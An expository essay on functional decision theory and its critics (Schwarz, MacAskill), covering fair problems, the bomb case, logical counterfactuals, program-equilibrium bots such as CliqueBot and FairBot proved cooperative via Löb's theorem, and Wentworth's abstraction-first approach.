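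*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory to philosophers in a peer-reviewed journal. The title refers to a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day, having correctly predicted where he will be. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, surviving is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under functional decision theory, he should stay, since he will die either way and staying saves the $1,000. Causal decision theory has no stable recommendation. If he expects to stay, he should expect Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe, but once he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safe.

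### Problems that depend only on what an agent would do

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theory is better because its followers get more utility. They admit that no theory can do best everywhere. Under *alphabetical decision theory*, for instance, an agent picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This is a bad way to choose, but a mind reader could give a million dollars to anyone who follows the theory and punish everybody else.

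They therefore compare theories only on what they call *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand, not on how the agent arrives at that behaviour. One of the paper's referees quotes a version with the wording "actual and counterfactual behavior", which makes explicit that what the agent would do also counts. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor fills the box for anyone who would take only that box, whatever their reason. The problem would be unfair if she scanned people's brains and left the box empty for followers of causal decision theory.

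A fair problem is roughly an environment that responds to an agent's policy but not to the text of its code. The hitchhiker problem is fair, but the one with the judge who pays for a comment on the first line is not. Agents with the same policy do equally well in every fair problem, so comparing agents on fair problems tests a theory only by what it recommends. This seems the right test for a theory of choice, because an agent can follow advice to take one box but not advice to have had a different first line.

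Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise a case that is a problem for the definition. Fiona follows functional decision theory. An experimenter has a copy of her and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Suppose the copy goes left. For everyone else, this is an ordinary problem in which going left is a mistake, but Fiona will be punished whatever she does, because the copy always does the same. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result with how a causal decision theorist does against a copy of himself, but they don't know how to define such matching problems in general.

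Restricting what information the environment uses won't exclude the case either. The experimenter's response depends only on the action taken, so the environment belongs even to the smallest of the three classes. It assigns the same outcomes to programs as an environment in which a sign on the wall says that going left costs money. It is unfair because the penalty for going left depends on Fiona's own decision function, which the assignment of outcomes doesn't record.

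The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that the word "depends" hides the dispute. If it means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better than functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. In terms of frames, we have to choose between a frame with "full" and "empty" columns and one with a single column before we can say whether the problem is fair, so the notion of a fair problem can't settle which frame is right.

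MacAskill (2019) makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that doing best in a class of problems nobody can define is a weak argument for a theory. He adds that appealing to the classic cases begs the question, since causal decision theorists believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. Both criticisms are fair, but neither refutes the more modest point that a theory shouldn't lose credit because somebody punishes people for following it.

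### Burning to death to save $100

Critics also object to what functional decision theory recommends. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, and the predictor left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take Left, because if the agent's decision function had output "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb.

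MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each option leads to should take the one with the best result, and that any theory that denies this is hopeless. Abram Demski replied in the comments that we should evaluate policies by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. A policy of taking Left despite a bomb then leads to burning with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, while taking Right costs $100 every time. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. This calculation justifies the policy, but MacAskill can accept it and still say that an agent looking at a bomb has a different question to answer.

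Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, the agent can adopt the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if it has a bomb". The simulated agent then takes Left, so there is a bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. If it does, the real agent sees the bomb, takes Right and loses $100. This policy never leads to burning, so there is no conflict. The case against functional decision theory requires the simulated agent to see the bomb too.

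Demski's answer also deals with a simpler objection. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus. If she chooses by her old probabilities, it seems that she should eat avocado. But she is using those probabilities to evaluate policies, and even before she had tasted either, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado regardless".

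In one of Schwarz's examples, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once and for all. Functional decision theory may tell him to refuse because people known to refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid blackmail. He agrees that being the sort of agent who refuses can be beneficial, but one could also build such an agent by giving a causal decision theorist enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in.

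In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed functional decision theory and faced the same choice. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he will be miserable. He is reasoning about what the theory recommends to everyone who follows it. His own choice can't affect whether he was born.

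### Is there a fact about which function a system computes?

Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have. If the function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from supposing that such a truth is false. Schwarz concludes that if we reasoned this way, we could infer that if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

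Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They assume that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on what. Their calculations depend heavily on this diagram, and they say that nobody yet knows how to derive it from observation the way Pearl derives causal diagrams.

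MacAskill raises a more basic problem with an imagined foreign calculator. It is just like ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If its minus sign means what ours does, it computes the negative of each sum. If the sign's absence means "negative" in that country, it computes the same function as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function it *really* computes. The same is true of a simpler device, a circuit whose output voltage is high exactly when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but "or" if low voltage means "true".

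If he is right, whether the predictor computes the agent's decision function may depend on our interpretation, and the advice in Newcomb's problem would then depend on it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they are agnostic about what computations are and that they speak of a shared function to simplify the exposition. Demski replies that this kind of indeterminacy also causes trouble for other theories, such as evidential decision theory when the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own actions, but this does not remove the problem.

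A better answer to the calculators is that we can translate between their displays by adding or removing a minus sign. Whichever notation we adopt, a different sum would change both displays. Functional decision theory requires this kind of connection between the agent and the predictor, and doesn't require them to compute the same function under one official interpretation. MacAskill anticipates this kind of reply and objects that, if we allow complicated enough translations, almost any physical process matches almost any computation. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice. A defender would have to say which translations are legitimate, and nobody in this exchange does.

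MacAskill also considers a predictor who doesn't model the agent at all. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a mere correlation, like the lesion, and recommends taking both boxes. The theory can therefore recommend different choices for two predictors with the same track record, because they make their predictions in different ways. In a fair problem, how the agent reaches its decision doesn't affect the outcome, but functional decision theory's advice still depends on how the environment reaches its prediction. MacAskill finds this implausible, since we could turn a lesion into a predictor in tiny steps, and at some step the advice would suddenly change.

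### Cooperating with an identical text

When two programs can read each other's code, each is an environment that responds to text for the other. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose their actions separately would both defect and get 1 each. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who instead submit programs, each of which receives the other's text before it acts. He called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

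Mutual cooperation is possible in such an equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two identical CliqueBots each get 2. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Barasz and colleagues note that others had described this program in the 1980s.

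If CliqueBot plays a copy of itself with an added comment, each program compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects, so both get 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the example of an added comment to show how fragile the equilibrium is.

The two programs in this match don't have quite the same policy, because each cooperates with a different text. We can also rewrite CliqueBot without changing its policy, by making a copy that stores the original's text and cooperates only with that text. When the two meet, the copy cooperates because the original's text matches the stored one, but the original defects because the copy's text differs from its own. The original gets 3 and the copy gets 0, although they would both treat any other program the same way.

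### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. FairBot reads the opponent's text too, but only to look for a proof about the opponent's behaviour.

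Let F be a FairBot and F′ a copy rewritten in another programming language. Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate, although one might expect that neither would find a proof and both would defect. Write □P for the statement that Peano arithmetic proves P. By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if □P, then P", it also proves P. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with F′, and B the statement that F′ cooperates with F.

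1. F cooperates if there is a proof that F′ does, so □B implies A. Likewise, □A implies B. Peano arithmetic can prove both implications from the texts of the programs.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

The proofs that F and F′ search for therefore exist, and both programs cooperate and get 2. The copy could use a somewhat different system of proof. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an opponent can't get 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

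A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues describe a version that checks every proof up to length N, and a bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result if N is large enough. They warn that the search might take impractically long and that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a *modal agent*, a program whose actions depend only on what it can prove about the opponent's actions against it and against certain simpler programs. They call two opponents *behaviourally equivalent* if, for each program, Peano arithmetic proves that the two act alike against it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats such opponents alike, because any proof about one opponent's actions can be converted into a proof about the other's. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it defects against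 a rewritten copy of itself with the same policy.

This sense of equivalence is stricter than having the same policy. Suppose one opponent always cooperates, and another cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it is consistent, both always cooperate. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot cooperates with the first opponent and defects against the second. Gaps like this are hard to avoid, because no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way.

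An opponent that reads a program's text can still treat behaviourally equivalent programs differently. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two act alike against every opponent. Suppose each plays against a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. FairBot and this opponent cooperate and get 2 each. JustBot also cooperates, because the opponent provably cooperates with FairBot. But the opponent defects against JustBot, so JustBot gets 0.

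An environment that responds only to behaviour can still treat programs unreasonably. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with the one that always defects. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no modal agent can do best against all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares could call TrollBot unfair because it rewards what a program would do in a different game, but this objection relies on their condition about the problem at hand, not on the distinction between behaviour and text.

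### Starting from an abstraction

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, John Wentworth suggests asking when we may describe a running program as an agent before asking what two copies of a program should do. The description keeps only the program's input-output behaviour, in the form "the output maximises this objective, given this input", and discards the loops, calculations and stored data.

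Wentworth calls such an abstraction valid if the discarded details of one part of the model give no further information about those of another. For example, astronomers can treat distant stars as points with a mass, a position and a momentum, because the swirling gas in one star is practically independent of the gas in another once we know these quantities.

Two copies of the same program don't satisfy this condition. If we describe each as a separate agent, we discard its internal structure, even though we could still use it to learn about the other copy's structure. Wentworth proposes drawing the boundary around both copies and treating them as one agent. For Emmy's two robots, this gives the frame with one column. Functional decision theory reaches a similar conclusion by considering what the agent should do, while Wentworth wants to derive it from which descriptions are accurate.

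He says the proposal has serious gaps. If the outcome depends only on what the copies do, it isn't clear why an agent should care about correlations between their inner workings. His tentative answer is that an agent can't treat its own behaviour as already known while it is deciding, so the shared structure is its evidence that the other copy will do the same. He isn't satisfied with this answer, and it doesn't cover two programs that have the same policy but were developed separately and share no structure. Two FairBots written by different programmers could be such a pair, and they would still cooperate, because each only needs a proof of what the other does.
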